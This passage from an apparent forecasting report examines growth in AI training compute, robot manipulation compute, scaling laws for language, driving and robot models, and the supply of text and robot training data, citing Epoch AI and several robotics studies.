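Training compute grows because developers use more chips at once, run them for longer and buy better ones. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training rises by a factor of 3.5 a year, and performance per dollar rises by a factor of 1.49. The product of the two is 5.2, close to the growth in compute, so most of the trend comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit.

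Run length could be an earlier limit on growth in training compute. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training. A developer that trains for too long ends up with a model built on outdated chips and methods, so beyond some length, it does better to start later. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 2.9 times. Epoch AI thinks this could happen after 2027, although developers could respond by adding chips faster or spreading a run over several sites.

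*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months and their power needs doubled every year. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, more slowly than training compute. Axel Campos and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI found that the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. Capacity has grown faster than power because chips have become more efficient.

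Forecasters get some advance warning from data centres because a one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If no other site is larger by then, the capacity of the largest site will have grown by only about 2.2 times a year since November 2026.

Chip supply also grows more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of new chips was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory limited output in 2025, but the supply of processor dies did not. Still, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, had doubled the computing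 power it shipped from one quarter to the next.

The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, as its data centres went from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's working AI compute at 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025. If the two companies started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five.

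After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. To keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about a trillion dollars. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. The companies have shown few signs of restraint so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

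A company's total compute can also grow while its largest training run does not. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares were 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and inference, which means running finished models for users. If final runs still took a tenth of research and development compute, they used about 5 percent of the company's total. OpenAI could therefore make one run much larger by moving chips from other work, if it judged the result worth the lost work.

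Reinforcement learning further complicates the count because chips work inefficiently while the model generates its attempts. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 5 to 20 percent of top speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent in pre-training. A company that shifts chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning will therefore record fewer FLOP for the same money, even if the resulting model is better.

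Users compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put annual growth at 3 to 4 times for the supply of tokens and about 10 times for demand, though it warned that the two are hard to compare. According to Epoch AI, capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A deployment forecast based only on FLOP would miss much of this gain.

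### Epoch AI's study of robot manipulation

Training compute is much less well documented for robots. The main source is an Epoch AI study of manipulation, meaning the handling of objects in tasks that range from folding laundry to electrical work. Epoch AI collected models from two public lists, two robotics experts and its own database, then added a few notable omissions. It kept only models that had been tested on a real manipulation task and estimated the training compute of 26 of them.

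To estimate the trend, they used 14 of these, selected by a rolling ranking of the five largest. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time and did the same for the largest AI models in any field. On 6 August 2025, the compute on the robot trend line was about 1 percent of that on the line for the largest models.

That percentage comes from comparing two fitted lines. The largest robot model of 2025 in the study used 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 0.3 percent of Grok 4's total. It was a version of Nvidia's Cosmos video model that Meta fine-tuned for robot control. The robot line is also uncertain, with a 90 percent interval in August 2025 of 5.7 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put robots at about 0.3 to 5 percent of the frontier line.

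| Robot model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt (Google) | June 2018 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rubik's cube hand (OpenAI) | October 2019 | 8.6 × 10²⁰ |
| PaLM-SayCan (Google) | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| RT-2 (Google DeepMind) | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10²³ |
| π0 (Physical Intelligence) | October 2024 | 6.1 × 10²² |
| GR00T N1.5 (Nvidia) | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Cosmos, fine-tuned (Meta) | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

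The robot line rises by a factor of about 4.5 a year, almost as fast as the frontier line. This trend supports premise 1 for robots too, but the individual models support it much less strongly. At that rate, compute should have grown about 20-fold in the two years after RT-2, but the largest model of 2025 used only 2.5 times as much as RT-2, and GR00T N1.5 used about as much as RT-2. Much of the slope comes from the very small models of 2018 and 2019.

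The totals also depend on what Epoch AI counts. It includes the full training history of every parameter that affects the robot's actions, because upstream models can improve perception and planning. RT-2's total therefore includes the compute used to train PaLI-X, the vision-language model Google built it from, and two older models that went into PaLI-X. Epoch AI does not count compute that developers use to generate training data. Nvidia generated data for GR00T N1 with Cosmos models, the largest of which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly 20 times GR00T N1's total.

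In PaLM-SayCan, a language model called PaLM chose which skill the robot should use next, and separate networks carried out the movements. PaLM was frozen, meaning that its parameters did not change during the robot work, but the rule still counts all of its training compute because its choices affected what the robot did. Counting it this way puts PaLM-SayCan about 90 times above the trend line for its date, although nobody had trained a robot policy on anything like that scale. PaLM-SayCan and a related Google system, Inner Monologue, are the largest entries in the study.

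Training specifically for robots uses much less compute. In a subset of ten models, GR00T N1.5 used the most, at about 10²³ FLOP. That is a sixth of the model's total training compute and 0.02 percent of Grok 4's, and Nvidia needed synthetic and simulated data to reach it. Growth in robot models' total training compute therefore largely reflects earlier growth in language and vision models, and gives little independent evidence about how fast robot-specific training is growing.

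Epoch AI also left out many models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate their compute even roughly. It surveyed papers and industry news in July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of larger training runs. Its estimates end there, so the 1 percent figure applies to the summer of 2025. If the robot trend continued to the end of 2026, it would reach about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the compute used to train GPT-4. Under Epoch AI's counting rule, a company could match that figure by building a policy on a larger language model, without recording any new demonstrations.

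### The case for a compute overhang

Epoch AI infers that robot developers could get more compute but lack effective ways to use it. Many of the strongest manipulation systems come from laboratories that also train far larger models, so these laboratories could have used more compute on their robots if it would have made them much better. Epoch AI suggests that scarce robot data and hardware constraints may both explain why they did not. If these limits ease, developers could quickly apply compute they already have, and robots could improve faster. Epoch AI calls this unused potential a compute overhang.

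The claim about access fits the study's data, since all 14 models behind the trend had a large technology company or OpenAI among their developers. The evidence that data is the constraint is weaker. It consists of private correspondence with experts and public commentary, such as a 2024 conference talk that contrasted the largest public robot datasets with the training text of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Two obstacles that more data would not remove could also limit training compute. A laboratory may earn more by using its chips for language models, and a robot policy often has to be small to run fast enough.

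Still, a rough calculation with π0 suggests that data is a serious limit. Its developers had 903 million recorded moments from their own robots. If each moment becomes 800 tokens, mostly from camera images, training the 3.3-billion-parameter model on all the recordings once takes 6 × (3.3 × 10⁹) × 800 × (9.03 × 10⁸), or 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. To use as much compute as Grok 4, the developers would have to repeat the recordings about 35,000 times. A model 100 times larger would need about 350 passes, and it would probably be too slow to control the robot directly. Long before 350 passes, the model would be memorising its demonstrations and learning little about unfamiliar kitchens.

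Compute can also help produce data. OpenAI trained its Rubik's cube hand in simulation, where more chips allow more practice. Developers can also train world models, which predict what a camera will see after a movement, and use them to generate examples. Both methods work only to the extent that simulated objects behave like real ones. If a simulator gets the friction of a wet plate wrong, more practice will reinforce the wrong grip. Teleoperation avoids that problem, but its output depends on people and robots, so more chips don't speed it up.

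The gap also dates back to at least January 2018, when the frontier line was already about 44 times as high as the robot line. By August 2025, it was 96 times as high. Large laboratories have had compute to spare for robots throughout that time without closing the gap, so the overhang alone is not enough to predict when a breakthrough will come. It matters more for how quickly robot compute could grow after one. At 4.5 times a year, robot compute takes about three years to grow a hundredfold, but a large laboratory with enough useful data could make the same jump in a single training run. A forecast that extended the robot trend would then predict the jump too late.

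## Scaling laws: how performance depends on size, data and compute

More compute brings a forecast date closer only if performance rises predictably with compute (premise 2). For language models, researchers have found such a relation over an enormous range of compute, but it predicts how well a model guesses the next word, not how useful the model is. For robots, more data and larger models usually help, but the gain varies so much between tasks and methods that nobody has found a general law yet.

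### The formula for language models

The usual scaling law for pre-training is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then choose the constants E, A, B, a and b that best fit the results. E is the error that would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the extra error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error due to limited data. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

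The table below uses invented constants, with E = 1.7, A = B = 400 and both exponents equal to 0.3. The compute column uses the rule compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Error from size | Error from data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.90 |
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.30 |
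| 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.85 |

Each row uses 100 times as much compute as the one before and halves the error above E, so the gains are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.15. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for the largest models, each step takes about 2.9 years, so exponential growth in compute produces smaller and smaller improvements. An error of 2.90 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5.5 percent, and an error of 1.85 means about 16 percent.

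Increasing only model size or only data soon stops helping. With 10 billion tokens, no model in this example can reach a loss below 2.10, however large it is. When the exponents for size and data are equal, increasing both by the same factor takes the least compute for a given improvement.

Halving a term requires multiplying its input by 2^(1/exponent). That factor is about 10 for an exponent of 0.3 and 1,024 for an exponent of 0.1, so a small mistake in the exponent can make a forecast badly wrong.

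*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, made these laws widely known. Sartor and Thompson list its exponents as 0.05 for compute and under 0.1 for both data and model size. Its curves had no floor E, and by the compute curve, halving the error takes about a million times as much compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, combined size, data and a floor in one formula. With their model Chinchilla, they showed that developers could get better results from the same compute by balancing size and data differently. Within two years, a forecaster who relied on the 2020 paper's advice would have been wrong about that balance, although the basic claim about scale survived.

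The constants in both papers are now out of date because developers have changed their model designs and training text. The formula also covers only prediction error. Sartor and Thompson caution that a larger model's abilities are often hard to predict, even when its error is easy to predict.

### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning changed

The formula has no term for reinforcement learning or for the compute used when running a model, which account for a growing part of progress in language models. A developer can therefore improve a model without changing N or D.

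In reinforcement learning, developers scale the number of scored attempts and the supply of tasks whose answers a program can check, such as programming problems. Pre-training still matters, but its data is different, such as text from web pages, so a scaling law fitted to one kind of training does not give the exponent for the other.

Longer reasoning takes more computation each time someone uses the model. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a dense model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens. If it first generates 20,000 tokens of intermediate steps, it uses about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 40 times as much. The model may score very differently on a hard test in the two cases, although its parameters are the same. Anyone forecasting a model's score therefore has to state how much computation it may use per question.

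A model can also use more computation by attempting a problem repeatedly. Suppose it solves a problem 5 percent of the time, its attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct solution. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then about 40 percent with ten attempts and about 92 percent with 50. Without a way to check the answers, most of this gain disappears, because the user doesn't know which attempt to keep.

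*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from the driverless-car company Waymo, reports a similar trade-off. Small models could compete with larger ones if they produced many predictions and a program grouped the similar ones. Beyond a crossover point, however, a larger model made better use of the same computation. More computation at the time of use can therefore replace only some training.

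### Robot studies that count completed tasks

Most robot studies fit the same kind of curve but replace L with the robot's failure rate or prediction error. Failure rates are closer to what a buyer cares about, but they are slow to measure because someone has to run the robot.

Sartor and Thompson's university preprint has the broadest collection of failure rates. They searched 327 papers for experiments that varied data, model size or compute and that recorded how often the robot succeeded. They found 424 such experiments and fitted a separate curve with a floor to each of the 214 that had at least three measurements. The average exponent was 0.28 for data, 0.25 for model size and 0.14 for compute, but all 24 compute experiments came from a single paper.

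The median exponents were lower than the averages, and they imply that halving the failure rate above the floor takes 24 times as much data, 56 times as many parameters or 736 times as much compute. The data exponent also depended heavily on the test. It averaged 0.39 for tasks that the robot had seen in training and 0.16 for unfamiliar ones. At those averages, halving failures takes about 6 times as much data on familiar tasks and nearly 90 times as much on unfamiliar ones. If a developer's data tripled every year, that would take 1.6 years for familiar tasks and 4.1 years for unfamiliar ones. A general-purpose robot needs progress on unfamiliar tasks, although the two averages come from only 15 and 27 experiments.

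Sartor and Thompson conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models do. This comparison is unreliable because their robot curves have a floor, while their language exponents come from Kaplan's curves, which have none. Leaving out the floor makes an exponent look smaller. In the invented example above, a researcher who ignored the floor, E, would see the error fall from 2.90 to 2.30 for a tenfold increase in both inputs and report an exponent of about 0.1 instead of 0.3. The comparison also sets robots' failure rates against language models' errors in predicting words, which are different quantities.

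Their evidence for a power law is also weaker than it looks. Power-law curves explained a median of 93 percent of the variation in the data experiments, compared with 60 percent for straight lines. But a curve with three adjustable constants can often pass exactly through three points, so part of the fit is automatic. The analysis also concentrates on the 87 percent of experiments with diminishing but positive returns, which leaves out any in which more data made the robot worse.

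*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes a better-controlled experiment. It tested whether a policy for one task learns more from new places and objects or from more repetitions in the same place. People recorded demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, which needs no robot and is easy to carry between rooms. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and setting a computer mouse on its pad.

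For each task, the team visited 32 places with a different object in each and recorded about 120 demonstrations per place. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these place-object pairs, with varying shares of the demonstrations. Each policy then controlled a real robot in eight new places with new objects. Testers scored each step of the task out of three, and the next policy to run was chosen at random to reduce the effect of their expectations on the scores.

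Each doubling of the number of pairs cut the gap to a perfect score by 33 percent for pouring and 38 percent for the mouse. Extra demonstrations in the same place with the same object helped at first but made almost no difference after about 50. The team used this result to plan data collection for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded about 90 percent of the time in new places.

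Model size mattered in only one part of the policy, which a single exponent for model size would not show. When Lin and colleagues enlarged the network that interprets camera images, the score for pouring rose from 0.66 to 0.90. Enlarging the network that produces the movements did not help, and the largest version did slightly worse. The image network also needed its earlier pre-training, without which the policy scored 0.03.

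Lin and colleagues tested each policy on one task, such as pouring, in new places, so their result doesn't show whether a robot can learn any chore. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report from the electronics company Xiaomi, comes closer to testing this. Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours of movements with hand-held grippers, but only had enough compute to run the scaling tests on about 20,000 hours. It pre-trained models on different shares of that data, gave each the same post-training on robot recordings, and tested them on four household jobs, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in places they had not seen.

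| Pre-training on gripper data | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

From 2,500 to 20,000 hours, failures fell from 47 to 25 percent, which gives a rough exponent of 0.30 if there is no floor. The last doubling alone gives 0.31. Both are close to Sartor and Thompson's average for data and imply that halving failures takes about ten times as many hours. The agreement may be partly luck, since Xiaomi tested only four jobs.

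Success also rose with model size, from 61 percent with 2.6 billion parameters to 75 percent with 5.1 billion and 79 percent with 10.5 billion. The second doubling helped much less than the first, and Xiaomi suspects that the amount of data had become the main limit. That would mean the A/N^a term had become small next to B/D^b.

### Robot studies that measure prediction error

A computer can calculate prediction error on thousands of recordings overnight, without a robot, so companies have used prediction error to study much larger collections of data.

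Baniodeh and colleagues used the largest collection, Waymo's roughly 500,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, cut into 30-second segments. Their model receives five seconds of history, including the positions and speeds of road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It predicts the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users, one numbered movement at a time. This is almost the same calculation as next-word prediction, and the error again fell as a power of training compute.

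The best balance between size and data for driving models differed from that for language models. For every tenfold increase in data, the best number of parameters rose about 32-fold. For the same training compute, the best language model is still about 50 times larger than the best driving model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need more examples because unusual situations are rare in ordinary traffic. Small models suit cars, which have to react quickly using their onboard computers.

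Waymo also tested its models in simulated traffic, where each choice affects what the car meets next. The driving scores improved with scale there too, although many specialists had doubted that a lower prediction error would make a better driver in such tests. This is encouraging for premise 2, but the result comes from the company's own simulator, and driving mostly requires avoiding contact, while a household robot has to touch things all the time.

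The largest dataset behind a published scaling law for robots that handle objects belongs to the robotics company Generalist AI. Its November 2025 report, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, describes 270,000 hours of people and robots handling things in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company pre-trained models on different portions of the data, trained them further on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well they predicted the next recorded movement. The prediction error followed a power law in the amount of pre-training data.

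In these tests, models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving with more data, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. If the same holds elsewhere, a laboratory that tests only small models could wrongly conclude that more data no longer helps.

Generalist AI also reports results from real robots. In blind comparisons, more pre-training raised the average success rate when the robot had only 5.6 hours of data for the task. The best cases reached 99 percent, but they relied on far more task data as well as pre-training, so they do not show what pre-training alone would achieve. The power law covers only prediction error. It has no floor, so it implies that the error would approach zero with enough data. In practice some error should remain, because even careful people fold the same shirt in slightly different ways.

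*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a preprint mostly from Meta, studies world models that predict how a movement will change the robot's camera images. The models work with compressed versions of the images, which a separate network produces. The robot receives a picture of the desired result, uses the model to simulate many possible movements, and carries out those predicted to bring it closest to that result.

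The training data came from 23 public datasets and 12 types of robot, and the models ranged from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. The team fitted four kinds of curve to the results of models with up to 2 billion parameters, then checked how well each curve predicted the errors of the models with 4 billion and 8 billion.

| Curve | Average miss, real robot arm (thousandths) | Average miss, simulated kitchens (thousandths) |
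|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power law with a floor | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Power law whose exponent changes with compute | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Broken Neural Scaling Law | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified Neural Scaling Law | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The prediction errors were around 0.2, so even the worst of these misses was small. The second curve, L = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C), did best on both tests. Here C is training compute, so the effective exponent changes steadily as compute grows. For the same image network and training data, the largest models are close to the floor on the fitted curve.

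Robots controlled by these models also became more capable with scale, but different abilities appeared at different amounts of compute. In simulation, the robots began to reach for a position successfully at around 10²⁰ FLOP, but could not push an object towards a target at all until around 10²². On a real arm, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped objects in 67 percent of attempts but completed a pick-and-place task in only 27 percent. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 60 and 21 percent.

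Prediction error can mislead for reasons that have little to do with scale. Most of a recording shows the arm moving through empty air, where a small deviation is harmless, but the same deviation during a grasp can make the robot drop the cup. If the demonstrator reached around a bottle on the left, a policy that reaches around it on the right is correct but has a large error. Lin and colleagues chose human scoring partly because they found that the error in predicted movements often did not match performance on the robot. Generalist AI reports that some models with high prediction error may be useful starting points for reinforcement learning, because they retain more than one way to do a task.

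| Study | Status | Range | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sartor and Thompson | University preprint | 327 papers; data typically varied tenfold | Completed tasks |
| Lin and colleagues | Peer reviewed | 1 to 32 pairs of place and object | Scores on real robots |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Company report | 2,500 to 20,000 hours | Prediction error and completed tasks |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Company report | Up to about 500,000 hours of driving | Prediction error; also simulated driving |
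| Generalist AI | Company report | Up to 270,000 hours | Prediction error; some completed tasks |
| Zholus and colleagues | Preprint, mostly from a company | 22 million to 8 billion parameters | Prediction error; also simulated and real tasks |

The companies have far more data than the universities, but they also sell or plan to sell the technology, and outsiders can't repeat most of their tests. Meta is a partial exception because it is releasing its models and code. The only peer-reviewed study in the table used at most 32 places.

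### Correlated recordings

Robot recordings often repeat one another, but a scaling law that measures data in hours or demonstrations counts each one as new information. If a robot picks up the same cup from the same counter a thousand times, the recordings look nearly alike, while a thousand web pages usually contain different texts.

Statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated measurements provide about an average. If n recordings from one place have a correlation of r with each other, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. If r is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, 50 recordings carry about as much information as 8.5 independent ones, and 500 carry only as much as 9.8. Training a network is more complicated than taking an average, but Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern when extra demonstrations in one place stopped helping.

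Developers describe the problem in their own data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* calls teleoperated recordings highly redundant and concentrated on a narrow range of tasks and places. *Mind to Hand* (2025), a report from the robot maker Astribot, says many recordings show the same object in similar positions, with movements clustered around the most common path. Astribot's program compares the paths of recordings with the same task label and removes near-duplicates.

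This objection is serious for any forecast based on hours of robot data, but it does not rule out a scaling law. Lin and colleagues found a regular curve when they counted places and objects. Hand-held grippers also make varied data cheaper to collect, and Xiaomi's success rates kept rising with more hours of data when the data came from many places. A forecaster should therefore count the new homes, workplaces and objects a dataset adds, since total hours can grow quickly while variety hardly grows.

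Tests can also be distorted when they resemble the training data, and Sartor and Thompson warn that robot studies often test on conditions that overlap with that data. A curve from such a study may largely show how well the policy has memorized the rooms it was trained in, and extrapolating from it would give too early a date for robots that work in unfamiliar homes.

### Fits over narrow ranges

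Many different curves look alike over a short range. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that Kaplan's scaling law for language models held over a factor of 10 million. In Sartor and Thompson's collection, the typical data experiment covered a factor of 10, and Xiaomi's covered a factor of 8.

Two of the four curves in *RoboJEPA* show how much the choice of curve can affect a forecast. For simulated kitchens at 10²³ FLOP, roughly the compute of the largest model, the fitted constants give an error of 0.17 with the ordinary power law and 0.18 with the curve whose exponent changes. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the predicted errors are 0.14 and 0.17. The first forecast suggests that a hundredfold increase in compute would still bring a large gain, while the second suggests that the current approach is almost exhausted. This difference could reasonably decide whether a company builds a new data centre.

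Lin and colleagues faced the same problem on a smaller scale. They had only six points per curve, too few to estimate a floor, so they left it out. Their curve for the mouse task predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs of place and object, about 37 times as many as they had tested. They left testing this prediction to future work. If bad lighting or a slipping gripper lowers the score by even 2 percent, however much data the policy is trained on, the policy will never reach 0.99.

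*RoboJEPA* provides a longer test. Its models cover a factor of nearly 5,000 in training compute, and the best curve predicted the performance of the largest models very accurately. However, the test was not completely independent, because the team used the same large models to choose between the curves. The test also extended the fit by only a factor of four in model size. This result supports using the curve to plan the next model, but a forecast for 2035 needs much more evidence.

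Even a long, smooth curve may not show when a robot will acquire a new skill. In 28 of the 400 experiments on data and model size in Sartor and Thompson's collection, the smallest version never succeeded but a larger one did. Such cases are probably more common, because researchers tend not to publish results for tasks at which their robots fail. On the pushing task in *RoboJEPA*, success rates below 10²² FLOP were all zero, so a forecaster who saw only those results would have had no upward trend to extrapolate.

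### Ways around a scaling law

A scaling law applies to the particular method it was measured on. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, a peer-reviewed paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, found power laws for both imitation learning and world models, but their constants depended heavily on the task, the network design and how the program divided its inputs into tokens. Sartor and Thompson report exponents from 0.03 to 0.31. Halving the error takes about nine times as much compute at an exponent of 0.31, but about ten billion times as much at 0.03. A change of design can therefore reduce error more than any realistic increase in scale.

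When Zholus and colleagues first tested their models on reaching around an obstacle, performance was barely related to compute, and a 300-million-parameter model beat one with a billion. The models had been trained to predict only two steps ahead. After the team changed the last phase of training to ten steps and added sharper images, performance improved predictably with model size. Predictable scaling had also failed with an earlier version of the image network. The final scaling law is real, but the team reached it by changing the method until performance scaled well.

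Amelia Michael, who blogs as ameliakmichael, made a broader version of this objection in August 2026. She starts from the point made earlier that language models and robots are weakly linked, because robotics companies mostly scale their own models on their own data. She argues that it could still be a mistake for forecasters to ignore language models and extend the robot curves, because a sufficiently capable general model might improve robots by a route that those curves do not include.

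One route is for the general model to control the robot directly. It could hardly keep a humanoid upright today, since balance requires hundreds or thousands of adjustments a second, but it could make the larger decisions and leave each movement to a smaller policy. Michael mentions Waddle Labs, a start-up trying to get coding agents such as Claude Code to write robot programs or call such policies.

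The other routes involve training. A capable model might work out the friction and other physical properties that simulators now model inaccurately, so that policies trained in simulation would work on real objects. It might infer the missing movements from the huge amount of existing video, or invent a better training method. Robotics companies could then make rapid progress without collecting much new data.

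*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a concrete example of the first route. It connects GPT-6 Astra, a leading language model from OpenAI, to a set of robot tools through the company's coding agent, Codex. A person demonstrates a new task a few times. The agent identifies the steps that the demonstrations share and writes a reusable procedure for each, with a test of whether it worked. It then adapts the procedures to the scene in front of it and stores the ones that succeed. Learning a task this way does not change any model's parameters.

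The system succeeded in 99.9 percent of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and in 92.4 percent on a harder version with altered conditions. The robot's abilities grew through stored procedures, which no scaling law for vision-language-action models includes as a variable, so none would have predicted these results. Such a system could also benefit from a better language model as soon as one appears, so the two fields are more closely linked than Michael describes.

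The result does not yet show that the bypass works in real homes. The agent depends on other software that people had to build for grasping, collision checks and continuous control. Without demonstrations, it could complete some tasks, but not reliably enough for the team to keep the procedures. Nie and colleagues propose their own scaling law, in which errors fall as the robot accumulates reusable experience, but they present it as a hypothesis to test.

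Michael concedes that advanced robots may need physical data that no model can infer from text or existing video, and that collecting it may take years of tedious teleoperation. The one partial exception she cites is the humanoid maker Figure, which trained a robot to navigate using only video of people. But the robot learned only navigation this way, Figure apparently recorded the video for the purpose, and the robot's underlying movements still came from teleoperation and simulation.

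She also considers the opposite possibility, that ordinary scaling of robot policies might reach human-level skill before general models help much. In that case, the existing curves would be the right ones to extend, provided someone measures them over a much wider range.

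## How much training data there is, and how fast it grows

A scaling law gives the amount of data needed for a certain improvement, but it doesn't show whether anyone will have that data in time. Language model developers began with an enormous stock of existing text, and they may soon have used most of it. Robot developers began with almost nothing and have to pay for nearly every hour of data they record, but their collections have recently grown very fast.

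### The stock of human text

GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the largest models are now trained on tens of trillions, according to *How to Train Your Robot*, an article in the Construction Physics newsletter. The article also cites Epoch AI's estimates that training datasets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s and that the stock of good, accessible text was about 300 trillion tokens in 2024.

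People keep writing, so the stock of human text grows too, but much more slowly than the datasets. Suppose the largest dataset holds 30 trillion tokens, the stock holds 300 trillion, and new writing adds 10 percent a year. If datasets keep quadrupling every year, the largest will match the stock in ln(10) / ln(4 / 1.1), or 1.8 years. If everyone stopped writing today, it would match the stock in 1.7 years, so new text delays the date by only about six weeks. The stock's growth matters more after that date, when datasets of human text could grow by only 10 percent a year.

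Datasets may not need to quadruple each year, however. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers split it evenly between larger models and more text, data grows each year by a factor of the square root of five, or about 2.2. At that rate, the datasets in the same example would match the stock in 3.2 years.

The best-known estimates of when developers will run out of training text come from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. In the first version of *Will we run out of data?* (2022), they expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. In their 2024 revision, they dropped this division and estimated that developers would use all public text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate. They changed their forecast because models trained on carefully filtered web pages had turned out to perform as well as models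 trained on books and scientific papers, which are much scarcer, and because models could learn from the same text several times with little loss.

The 2024 estimate of the stock ranges from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. In the example above, that tenfold range changes the date by only 1.8 years. The definition of usable text had a larger effect, and a forecaster in 2022 could hardly have predicted it from past growth.

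### Synthetic text and checkable tasks

Developers can also train a model on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each new model on the output of the one before, and rare content gradually disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that adding synthetic text to the original human text, instead of replacing it, avoided this collapse. Most developers would mix the two anyway, so collapse is a weak argument against synthetic data in general, though having a model rewrite existing text, such as an encyclopaedia, doesn't add any facts to it.

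Tasks with checkable answers add useful training data, because a checker can tell a correct solution from a wrong one that looks just as convincing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, without worked solutions. Its average score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

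In a hypothetical example, a model makes 64 attempts at each of 10,000 problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. That produces 6.4 billion tokens, and if 5 percent of the attempts succeed, the developer has 32,000 correct solutions that nobody had to write. Producing them takes mostly compute, so for these tasks a developer can turn compute into data. The limit is then the supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard and that have a reliable checker. Programming has many such problems, but nobody can write a program that reliably grades legal advice or a novel.

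By 2026, running out of human text no longer implies that progress will end. The token count has also become a worse measure of the data that matters. Premise 1 will probably stop holding for human text within a few years, and there is no comparably long record of growth for the data that replaces it.

### What each source of robot data records

Robots have no equivalent stock of training data. A complete recording would include the robot's visual input, movements and touch data, but every source either leaves out some of this or is expensive.

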